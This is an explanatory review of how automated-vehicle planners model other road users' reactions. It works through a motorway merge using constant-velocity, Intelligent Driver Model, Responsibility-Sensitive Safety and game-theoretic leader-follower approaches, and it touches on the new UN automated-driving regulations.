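# Interaction-awareness in automated driving: how planners model other road users and where simple models fail

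## What interaction-awareness means for an automated car

Interaction-awareness is the ability of an automated vehicle's software to take into account that other road users will react to what the vehicle does. An automated vehicle (AV) is one whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions. Other road users are the drivers, riders, cyclists and pedestrians who share the street with it. They and the AV adjust to each other. For example, a driver may let the AV in or shut it out, and a pedestrian may step off the kerb or wait. Engineers call the vehicle whose decisions are under discussion the ego vehicle, and the part of its software that chooses its path and speed the planner.

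Reactions are hard to model, and many planners rely on much simpler assumptions. Some treat a nearby car as an object moving at constant speed. Others give its driver a fixed rule for following the car ahead, or treat the driver as a rational agent who knows what the AV is about to do. How much harm these simplifications cause is an open question. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner whose forecast ignores its own plan becomes overly cautious, however accurate the forecast is. Yet they also report that on nuPlan, a widely used simulation benchmark drawn from real driving, the strongest existing planners that reason about surrounding traffic used constant-speed forecasts, and that richer models of reaction had not produced better driving before their own planner.

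### From sensors to steering

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual software as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) gather raw data. Perception uses the data to work out which space is free, what objects are present and how they move. The planner picks a path and a speed, control converts these into steering and pedal commands, and actuators carry them out. Prediction comes between perception and planning, and forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) further divides planning into decision-making, which selects an action such as a lane change to the left, and path-planning, which works out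 the exact trajectory.

Perception represents a driver as little more than a box with a position, a heading and a speed. Prediction estimates where the box will go, and planning treats those predicted positions as areas to avoid. When the AV moves, people see it and respond, and its sensors pick up their response a moment later. In a strict chain from perception to prediction to planning, the forecast doesn't take the AV's plan into account, so the planner commits to a path without any estimate of that response.

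Commercial systems no longer follow the chain so neatly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses the sensor data, a vision-language model that interprets rare and complex scenes, and a decoder that uses both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate the AV's own trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. The system still represents people as separate items, since the fusion module breaks the scene into dozens of objects, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, likewise shows one decoder producing both driving actions and predictions of other agents. A shared decoder allows the plan and the forecast to influence each other but doesn't guarantee it, because the decoder could still predict other road users'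 movements first and then fit the AV's path around them.

### Interaction, intention and reaction

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines interaction more strictly than everyday speech, where any meeting of two cars counts, so that traffic researchers can apply the term to what they observe. The definition starts from the space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future, even if they are not yet on a collision course. Interactive behaviour is behaviour that would have been different, or absent, without the conflict. An interaction requires at least two road users to behave interactively over the same conflict.

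Requiring both road users to adapt excludes much ordinary traffic. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a car goes by, and the driver neither changes speed nor visibly looks. Only the pedestrian has adapted, so Markkula and colleagues do not count this as an interaction. Likewise, an AV that gives way to people who take no notice of it is not interacting with them. Crosato and colleagues adopt these definitions but use the word "interaction" more loosely. They also include a driver who plans around the turn signal of a car in another lane, even when no conflict is expected. The narrower sense suits questions of harm better, because a collision or standoff needs two parties who want the same piece of road.

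An intention is what a road user means to do next. No sensor measures it, so Crosato and colleagues describe it as a hidden variable that the software can keep alongside position and speed and estimate from movement. A reaction is behaviour that would have been different if the ego vehicle had acted differently. A road user's reaction can differ from their intention. For example, a driver may intend to hold speed but then brake because the ego vehicle has moved across, and a forecast based only on the driver's intention would miss the braking.

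Road users also communicate through movement. Markkula and colleagues distinguish behaviour that achieves movement, behaviour that signals it and behaviour that requests it from others, and a single act can do more than one of these. An AV that drifts towards the lane marking both moves and shows where it is heading. Its turn indicator signals without moving the car. A driver who flashes the headlights may be asking for room or offering it, and the AV has to work out which.

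### A merge at 20 metres per second

An AV might have to merge 15 m ahead of another car while both are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). At that speed, the car behind covers 15 m in three quarters of a second. If the AV holds its speed and the lane change takes four seconds, the driver behind can ease off, carry on or speed up. Even a mild acceleration or deceleration of 1 m/s², sustained for those four seconds, would change the gap by 8 m.

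| Driver behind | Speed after 4 s | Gap after 4 s | Time to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows at 1 m/s² | 16 m/s | 23 m | 1.4 s |
| Holds speed | 20 m/s | 15 m | 0.75 s |
| Closes up at 1 m/s² | 24 m/s | 7 m | 0.3 s |

In the last case, the car behind is also gaining on the AV at 4 m/s, and if neither changes speed, they collide 1.75 seconds later. A planner that requires a one-second gap can accept this merge only if the other driver slows.

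In real merges, drivers adapt to each other more than the table suggests. *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024) analyses one merge from vehicle tracks recorded on German motorways. The merging car began ahead but much slower. Its driver sped up while the driver behind slowed down, which settled who would go first. Just before crossing the line, the merging driver sped up again, only to widen the gap. Siebinga also describes a video of an AV in the same position. The AV drives to the end of the merging lane and stops, while a human-driven car behind it merges without trouble. The AV stays there even when the filming car leaves it a large gap. This looks like the freezing robot problem, in which a planner rates every way forward as unsafe and stops, although people would have made room. That diagnosis is a plausible guess, because the video doesn't show what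 the planner computed.

### Two conditional probabilities

A predict-then-plan system forecasts the others first and then plans as if the forecast did not depend on the plan. An interaction-aware planner takes into account how others will react to each action it considers. In symbols, the first works with

P(others' motion | past)

and the second with

P(others' motion | past, ego plan).

The vertical bar means "given". Both planners choose the plan with the lowest expected cost, where cost is some mixture of collision risk, delay and discomfort. In predict-then-plan, changing the plan changes only the AV's own path, while the possible futures and their probabilities stay fixed. In interaction-aware planning, changing the plan also changes those probabilities.

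Some invented numbers show the effect on the merge. Suppose that in recorded traffic one driver in five in the AV's position merges and the rest stay in lane. When they merge, the driver behind slows 70% of the time; when they stay, 5% of the time. A forecast that leaves out the plan has to average over both:

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18.

The predict-then-plan system therefore uses the same 18% chance that the other car will slow, whether the AV stays in its lane or merges. That estimate is too high if the AV stays and far too low if it merges, so the AV passes up a merge that would have worked seven times in ten.

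Forecasts of the second kind are called ego-conditioned predictions. The usual method, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), is to sample a set of candidate ego trajectories, forecast everyone else's motion separately for each, and pick the best combination. The forecasting model in *INTERACT* predicts the motion of all road users together in short steps. At each step, the software replaces the AV's predicted move with the planned one, and the model uses it to predict the others' next moves. Ego-conditioned prediction takes more computing than a single forecast, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* (2025) finds that most existing systems still predict first and plan second.

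Knowing the plan does improve the forecast. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained one model on 19 million recorded driving scenarios to predict a vehicle's motion with or without knowledge of another vehicle's path. Over more than eight million pairs of vehicles, the model's average position error fell by about 10% when it also received the path that the other vehicle went on to take. The error of the best of its six most likely guesses fell by about 3%. Both figures are averages over pairs that mostly did not interact, since interactions are rare in most driving data. The difference could be large in individual scenes. At one intersection, the model predicted that a car would probably drive through, but when given the other vehicle's path, it predicted that the car would yield.

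A conditioned forecast can still mislead. Tolstaya and colleagues give an example in which two cars in parallel lanes slowed because the traffic light had changed. Their model could not distinguish this from one car slowing because of the other. In the merge, human drivers may tend to move over after a cue that the recording missed, such as a glance from the driver behind. Merging and yielding would then occur together in the data, but fewer than the predicted 70% of drivers would yield to an AV that merged without the cue. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that conditioning a model on an action does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

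The two kinds of forecast also tend to lead to different errors. Ullrich and colleagues note that plans based on ego-conditioned forecasts are more aggressive, while plans based on unconditioned forecasts are more passive. An AV that wrongly expects drivers to hold their speed loses time, but one that wrongly expects them to yield may end up 7 m ahead of a car that is still accelerating.

The simpler scheme might also do well enough because planners recompute many times during a manoeuvre. A predict-then-plan AV can switch on its indicator because the rules require it, detect that the car behind has begun to drop back, and merge into the larger gap in its next forecast, without ever having predicted that reaction. The scheme works poorly mainly where other drivers won't make room until the AV has visibly committed itself.

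### Six simplifications

Planners and driver models (mathematical descriptions of how a person drives) leave out different things. Six omissions matter most, and each implies a different kind of driver following the AV.

- Other road users do not react. The car behind continues at 20 m/s whatever the AV does.
- They react only to the car ahead. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car ahead, is the best-known case. The driver ignores the indicator and the drift, and brakes only once the AV counts as the car ahead.
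- They are rational. The driver always picks the option with the best balance of delay and risk. Game-theoretic planners commonly start here, though Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, cite evidence that people depart from it in simple economic games and in traffic alike.
- They know the AV's plan. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) forecasts the human driver as though that driver had known the AV's future path. A real driver has a blinking light and a drifting car to go on.
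- They only respond and never negotiate. The driver takes the AV's move as settled, and never speeds up to make it drop back or flashes the headlights to wave it in. Siebinga and colleagues call the general form the one-way interaction assumption: one party responds and the other does not respond in turn. They accept it for car-following and reject it for merging.
- The planner treats one forecast as certain. If slowing is the likeliest response, the AV prepares for that alone. Ma and colleagues give the example of a left turn across traffic, where an empty crossing is the most likely future but a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle may decide whether accelerating is defensible.

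A planner can drop one of these and keep the rest, so it can be interaction-aware and still simple in other ways. Some planners model interaction explicitly by computing a single joint solution for all the vehicles in a scene, but *Driving is a Game* (2025) warns that they often assume full compliance from everyone else, which can make them overconfident. None of the six is wrong in every situation. Scenes in the data of Tolstaya and colleagues typically held 10 to 32 cars, but very few of them mattered to the AV's plan, and a crude forecast may work just as well for the rest.

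### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can prove that a planner with a given flaw in its model of other road users must freeze, or must cut in too boldly, under stated conditions. It doesn't establish how often those conditions occur on real roads. Recordings of human driving help answer that question because they show what people did in real gaps at real speeds. Siebinga found that drivers in closely similar situations chose different manoeuvres, and carried out the same manoeuvre in different ways, which counts against treating one forecast as certain. But a recording shows only how drivers reacted to what actually happened. If the merging car waited, the recording doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted if the car had merged.

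Simulation can run the merge both ways, but the result is only as reliable as the simulated road users. In log replay, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such traffic "completely indifferent to your actions". Reactive agents, which are simulated road users that respond to the ego vehicle, fix this problem. However, they are themselves driver models, so a planner may do well simply because it shares their simplifications.

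Experiments with human participants, rather than simulated people, usually take place in a driving or walking simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025) caution in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* that such studies often fix in advance what the vehicle and the participant may do, so they can make a planner seem more robust than it is or miss rare, dangerous behaviour.

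Crash and recall files, such as those on the 2016 collision between a Google test car and a bus, can link an actual harm to a specific wrong prediction. They leave out the times when the same prediction was right, so they can't show how often it fails. Observers of everyday traffic can record the hesitations, blocked lanes and misunderstandings that never appear in crash files. But they see only how the car moved, so they can't tell whether an automated car that stops at the end of a merging lane misjudged the driver behind or failed to detect the gap.

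## Simple models: constant speed, car-following rules and worst-case limits

A planner that leaves out people's reactions must still assume something about where they will be while it carries out its plan. It commonly does this in one of four ways. It can extend everyone's present motion in a straight line, move each driver by a car-following rule, use a forecast from a neural network trained on recorded traffic, or make no forecast and keep enough distance to avoid a collision even in the worst case that its designers consider reasonable. These approaches lead to quite different assumptions about the driver behind in the merge, where the AV plans to move into a lane 15 m ahead of another car and both are travelling at 20 m/s.

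### Constant velocity

The simplest forecast assumes that every road user keeps their present speed and direction:

position after t seconds = position now + velocity now × t.

In the merge, the predicted gap stays at 15 m, whether or not the AV indicates or changes lanes. Whether the AV may merge then depends only on the gap its designers require. The merge is allowed if they require only that the cars don't touch, but not if they require a one-second gap, which is 20 m at this speed. The AV could gain the missing 5 m by driving 1.25 m/s faster for four seconds.

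If the other driver speeds up or brakes at a steady rate a, a constant-velocity forecast is wrong by ½at² after time t. At 1 m/s², the error is 8 m over the four seconds of the merge, but only 5 mm over the tenth of a second before a fast planner replaces its forecast. Frequent replanning is probably the best argument for constant velocity, and it may help explain the good results on nuPlan, but this argument is weaker for manoeuvres that the AV can't easily abandon halfway.

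Engineers still build such planners. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Every tenth of a second, it plans the next three seconds, assuming that the vehicles around it keep a constant velocity. Under its headway rule, the AV should stay at least 1.5 seconds' travel from each predicted position, which is 30 m at 20 m/s. The merge leaves less room than that. The rule measures the distance between vehicle centres in any direction, so the AV violates it almost as badly when a car is diagonally behind in the next lane as when a car is directly behind. The rule therefore does little to discourage the lane change. It also has the lowest priority, with a penalty weight of 1, compared with 100 million for collisions.

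Hajieghrary and colleagues list constant-velocity prediction among their planner's limitations, and they ran a small test of how much it mattered. In 30 recorded scenes, they replaced each vehicle's current velocity with its average velocity over the next three seconds of the recording. The planner's scores on safety and traffic rules did not change, which suggests that a better estimate of speed adds little. The test doesn't show whether predicting drivers' reactions would help more, because the substitute was still a constant velocity and came from drivers who were not reacting to this planner.

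Crosato and colleagues call it unrealistic to treat people as moving obstacles, because people keep adapting to the situation. Pedestrians are perhaps the clearest example. A person waiting at the kerb has a velocity of zero, so a constant-speed model predicts that they will stay there indefinitely. But in the studies Crosato and colleagues review, pedestrians felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when an approaching car slowed early and braked lightly. An AV that slows as a precaution may therefore prompt a pedestrian to cross when its model predicts that they will wait.

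### The Intelligent Driver Model

Car-following rules let drivers react, but only to the vehicle directly ahead. The early rules gave odd results in situations like the merge. In many of them, a driver brakes in proportion to how fast they are closing on the car ahead. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the driver behind doesn't brake, however small the gap, and would carry on at 20 m/s with the AV 15 m in front. A rule by Newell instead ties a driver's speed to the gap. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, a minimum gap of 2 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, the same driver would slow from 20 to 7.5 m/s within a reaction time of about one second.

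Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), set out the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as a remedy for both faults. It gives the acceleration of the following car as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like to reach on an empty road, a the maximum acceleration and s the actual gap, from bumper to bumper. The desired gap s* depends on the situation:

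s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here s₀ is the gap the driver keeps in standing traffic, T the time gap they prefer when moving, Δv the speed at which they are closing in, and b their comfortable braking rate. The term (v/v₀)⁴ makes the driver accelerate less as they near the desired speed. The term (s*/s)² makes them brake when the actual gap is shorter than the desired one, and because it is squared, halving the actual gap quadruples the term.

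To apply this to the merge, take a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². As long as the AV remains in its own lane, the driver behind has an open road and the gap term vanishes:

1 × [1 − (20/30)⁴] ≈ 0.8 m/s².

Once the AV is in the lane, the gap is 15 m. The speeds are equal, so the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m, and

1 × [1 − (20/30)⁴ − (32/15)²] ≈ −3.75 m/s².

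The modelled driver speeds up while the AV is indicating, then brakes firmly once the AV is in its lane. If the AV holds 20 m/s, the driver eventually settles about 36 m behind.

The calculation assumes that the AV changes lane instantly. Suppose instead that the lane change takes four seconds and the software starts to count the AV as the car ahead only at the halfway point. By then the driver behind has reached about 21.5 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 13.4 m. With the comfortable braking rate set to 2 m/s², the formula gives a deceleration of about 11 m/s², which few cars can manage. Ignoring the indicator for two seconds has turned firm braking into an emergency stop. A real driver would probably have lifted off the accelerator well before then.

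An IDM forecast depends on the AV's plan, but only through which vehicle is ahead. The modelled driver can neither yield early nor refuse to yield. Once the AV is in front, the formula makes the driver brake as hard as necessary to avoid a collision. Treiber and colleagues present this freedom from collisions as an advantage of the model, and it is one for simulating a motorway. But when a planner uses the model to decide whether to cut in, nearly any gap looks survivable unless the planner also considers how hard the other driver has to brake. Constant velocity errs the other way, since it ignores the possibility that the other driver would make room.

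The IDM works best in ordinary following. A driver approaching a standing queue at speed v, with a gap s, needs to brake at v²/(2s) to stop in time. At 20 m/s, that is 1 m/s² from 200 m away, 2 m/s² from 100 m and 4 m/s² from 50 m. If the driver finds 2 m/s² comfortable, the IDM's braking term gives roughly 0.5, 2 and 8 m/s² at those distances. The modelled driver therefore brakes gently when there is plenty of room and harder than necessary when the gap is short, which brings the situation back under control.

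Treiber and colleagues also compared the model with congestion on German motorways, drawing their examples from about 100 traffic breakdowns. They simulated stretches of up to 13 km, using only the flow and speed measured at either end. By varying a single parameter, the time gap, they reproduced the main patterns of congestion in between, even though every simulated driver was identical. This is good evidence about how jams form and spread, but much weaker evidence about any one driver. The study also deliberately kept to situations where lane changes did not matter.

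Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, reach a similar conclusion about where simple models are enough. They ask how much a model of a human driver can be simplified before encounters with that driver turn out differently. They think car-following allows a lot of simplification, since a person driving among simulated cars might notice little difference if those cars kept to normal speeds and decelerations. Merging seems to need a much more detailed model, including drivers who signal what they want and respond to others' signals. They describe these requirements as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

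They also warn that modelling drivers who never react late or brake too hard could lead to an AV that isn't defensive enough. They think this may be fairly easy to fix, because a simple model could draw its reaction times and decelerations from a range that includes the rare extremes.

Simulators also commonly use the IDM to move the other cars because it is simple. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) use it for the reactive cars in nuPlan, but replay recorded pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour they consider too uncooperative to model easily.

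### Forecasts learned for each road user separately

Besides the gap and two speeds that the IDM uses, a neural network trained on recorded traffic usually takes in the lane map and the recent movements of all nearby road users, including the AV. It can therefore learn that drivers often slow down after a car beside them starts to drift into their lane, a reaction the IDM cannot represent.

Such networks normally predict several possible futures, because a single average can be a path that nobody would take. If half of all drivers pass a stopped van on the left and half on the right, the average path runs through the van. So for each road user the network produces a handful of paths and a score for each. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

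probability of path k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all paths.

For the driver behind in the merge, the network might give a score of 1.2 to holding speed, 0.2 to closing the gap and 0 to slowing. The formula turns these into 60%, 22% and 18%. During training, the software compares the predicted paths with the one the driver took, moves the closest prediction nearer to it and raises that prediction's score. After enough examples, paths given a probability of 18% should match what drivers do roughly 18% of the time.

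Like the 18% in the earlier calculation, this figure averages over drivers who merged and drivers who stayed. The network can raise it once the AV has begun to indicate or drift, because those movements are part of its input. Before then, it can do so only if its designers also give it the AV's plan.

Forecasting each road user separately creates another difficulty. Suppose the 15 m space ahead of the driver behind also attracts a car from the lane on the far side, and in recorded traffic exactly one of the two always takes it. Half the time the driver behind closes up, and half the time the other car moves over. A network that looks at each car on its own can learn both figures perfectly. A planner that treats them as independent then multiplies them:

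| | Far car moves over | Far car stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver behind closes up** | 25% (never happens) | 25% (really 50%) |
| **Driver behind holds back** | 25% (really 50%) | 25% (never happens) |

Half of the total probability has gone to two futures that can't occur. In one, the two cars collide. In the other, both leave the space free, so the planner assigns a one-in-four chance to a gap that never opens. Each forecast is right about its own car, but together they leave out how the cars' actions depend on each other, and making each forecast more accurate would not fix this.

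Engineers accept this partly because the number of combinations in a joint forecast grows so quickly with the number of cars. Ten cars with six possible paths each have 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million. Most of these don't matter, and problems arise only among the few cars heading for the same piece of road. In a merge, however, those are the cars the AV has to plan around.

### Worst-case limits

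In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that avoids probabilities altogether. They wanted rules that engineers could prove things about, because they doubted that anyone could establish an AV's safety by counting miles. They estimated that an AV would have to drive some 30 billion miles to show a fatality rate of one per billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

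No rule can guarantee that an AV never has an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Preparing for everything that others could physically do would also make driving impossible. RSS therefore requires only that the AV never cause an accident and that it be able to cope with reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalise this in five rules, of which "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly" matter most for the merge.

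The following distance comes from imagining an unlucky sequence of events. The car ahead, at speed u, suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at a rate b_front. It stops after u²/(2·b_front). The car behind, at speed v, needs a response time ρ to notice, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate A throughout. It covers vρ + ½Aρ² in that time and ends up at speed v + Aρ. It then brakes at b_rear, the least that the rule demands of it, and needs a further (v + Aρ)²/(2·b_rear) to stop. Because the car behind brakes more gently than the car ahead, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, so no moment in between needs checking. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

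d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2·b_rear) − u²/(2·b_front).

With a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², two cars at 20 m/s need

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m.

This is nearly three times the gap in the merge, so with these values the AV would be cutting in recklessly. But the result is very sensitive to the values.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
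|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The car behind takes 1 s to respond | 63 m |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 68 m |
| The car behind brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |

The 15 m merge becomes acceptable if the driver behind can brake as hard as the AV, but even 60 m is too little if they respond as slowly as many people do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming harder braking by the car ahead covers more of what might happen but makes the AV more defensive, until it treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the assumed values, because doing so means deciding what drivers may assume of one another.

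The 8 m/s² is the hardest braking the car behind must be ready for, however unlikely it is. If the car ahead brakes harder, the guarantee no longer holds. Because none of these numbers is a prediction, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a social rule that permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, with the line between them depending on what a particular society accepts.

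In exchange, RSS offers a proof that a car that starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe, will either regain a safe distance or stop before it hits anything. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment, so it covers the whole drive. The argument also treats one pair of vehicles at a time. The AV computes the acceleration that each neighbour allows and uses the lowest, so it needs no joint forecast and avoids the impossible combinations that separate forecasts can produce. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars obeying the rules for driving in line do not collide.

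Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that an AV should change lanes only if everyone else could continue undisturbed, since such an AV would block traffic. Their RSS rule is more permissive than a constant-speed forecast when the car behind is faster. If that car approaches at 25 m/s, the constant-speed forecast always ends in a collision unless the AV speeds up. RSS lets the AV move in if the gap is at least about 76 m, because the driver behind can reasonably be expected to slow down.

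At equal speeds, the comparison reverses. A constant-speed planner set to keep a one-second gap requires 20 m, while RSS with the values above requires 43 m. To merge between two cars while keeping that distance from each, the AV would need a space of roughly 90 m, or about four and a half seconds of traffic. Such spaces may be rare on busy motorways. A planner that holds strictly to these limits could wait a long time at the end of a merging lane, which is one way the freezing robot problem can arise. RSS can account for a driver who is making room only after the gap has grown.

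### Who sets the assumptions

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, turns part of this idea into a common checklist of the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake or accelerate and how long they might take to respond. Whoever applies the standard chooses the numbers, so two developers can both follow it and still disagree about whether the AV may merge.

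The new UN rules on automated driving are even less specific. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the two texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the UN Regulation will bind every party to the underlying agreement that has not objected or opted out by the date it enters into force.

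Neither text sets the kind of fixed following distance or braking rate that the inventors of RSS had hoped for. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the global regulation. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that they must support this case with virtual, track and road tests and keep monitoring the vehicles after launch. Some countries may go further. China's representative told the working party in January that the country's national regulation would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

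The draft global regulation on automated driving systems requires an AV to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is a precedent for this idea. Markkula and Dogar cite its "attentive human driver performance model" as a benchmark for AVs in safety-critical situations. That model represents the person who would otherwise be driving the AV. It helps to judge how well the AV responds when someone cuts in front of it, but it does not predict how others will respond when the AV cuts in.

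This does not settle whether the AV should merge, because a careful driver's decision to enter a 15 m gap may well depend on seeing the car behind ease off. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would let manufacturers compare the AV with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. The working group has not yet decided the matter. Its agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes careful-driver assessments and interactions with other road users.

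## Planners that compute how others will react

To merge ahead of a driver who won't make room until the AV moves over, a planner has to compute how the driver will respond to that move. This requires assumptions about what the driver wants, what they know of the AV's plan and how far ahead they think.

### The merge as a game

Game theory is the usual starting point. Each side chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both choices. The numbers below are invented, and each cell lists the AV's reward first and the other driver's second.

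| | Driver slows | Driver closes up |
|---|---|---|
| **AV merges** | 4, 2 | −10, −10 |
| **AV waits** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Going first is worth most. If both hold back, both lose time, and if both press on, they nearly collide.

*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives an example in which one of two cars does better by yielding, whatever the other does. Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic, and the table above has none. When no dominant strategy exists, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing alone. This merge has two obvious ones. In one, the AV merges and the driver slows; in the other, the AV waits and the driver closes up. In a third, both choose at random. The AV can't tell from the rewards alone which equilibrium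 the driver has in mind.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives this as one of three reasons for not modelling people as players who solve the whole game. The other two are that the computation is intractable and that people don't make everyday decisions this way.

Level-k reasoning makes weaker assumptions about how far ahead people think. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a level-0 driver as naive and uncooperative. A level-1 driver picks the best action assuming everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 driver assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. The paper cites an economics experiment in which people usually got no further than level 2.

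Suppose a level-0 AV always merges and a level-0 driver always closes the gap. At level 1, the AV predicts that the driver will close the gap, so it waits, while the driver expects the AV to merge and slows, so both hold back. At level 2, each predicts that the other will hold back, so both go. Each level requires only one more best response, so the model takes little computation, and it can produce the standoffs and near misses that happen on real roads. But the AV must estimate the other driver's level. If it plans at level 2 for a level-1 driver and meets a level-2 driver instead, both go and nearly collide.

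### Leader and follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, avoided the choice between equilibria by letting the AV move first. The other driver takes the AV's plan as settled and finds the best reply to it. If u is the AV's plan, h the driver's and x the present traffic situation, the driver's reply is

h*(u) = the h that maximises R_driver(x, u, h),

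where R_driver is the driver's total reward over the next few seconds. The AV then chooses

u* = the u that maximises R_AV(x, u, h*(u)).

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. In the table, the driver's best reply to a merge is to slow, which gives them 2 rather than −10, and their best reply to waiting is to close up, which gives them 4 rather than 1. The AV therefore expects a reward of 4 for merging and 2 for waiting, so it merges. If the driver led instead, by the same reasoning the driver would close up and the AV would wait. The outcome depends on who leads, which in this model is the AV.

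The model assumes that the driver knows the AV's entire plan over the planning horizon. This assumption is easier to defend when the horizon is short, since a driver who sees a car drifting across can guess what it will do in the next second or two. The AV also needs an estimate of the driver's reward, which it gets from inverse reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the reward that makes recorded driving most probable. The reward is typically a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars, and the method finds the weights.

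Computing the plan is harder than the two formulas suggest, because every candidate plan for the AV requires a solution to the driver's problem as well. The planner can save work by calculating how the driver's best reply shifts when its own plan shifts slightly. Suppose the driver would have to brake at m to restore their preferred gap after the AV cuts in. They dislike braking, at a rate d, and they also dislike leaving the gap short:

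R_driver = −d² − (m − d)².

The reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero, 2m − 4d = 0, so the driver brakes at half of m. For every extra 1 m/s² that the AV's move calls for, the driver provides 0.5. Most reward functions have no such tidy solution, but the same ratio follows from their second derivatives at the current best reply:

change in reply = −(∂²R/∂d²)⁻¹ × ∂²R/∂d∂m = −(−4)⁻¹ × 2 = ½.

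With this ratio the planner can improve its plan in small steps. It carries out only the first action, observes what happened and plans again. Small steps can still lead to a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best available, and Dragan lists escaping such plans in real time among the unsolved problems.

The optimisation produced several familiar manoeuvres that no one had programmed as signals. Sadigh and colleagues describe an AV that merges in front of a driver to slow them down, blocks two lanes to make them take a third, and backs up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver goes first. A follow-up, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), found this planner more efficient than one that treats drivers as moving obstacles. Both papers report support from user studies.

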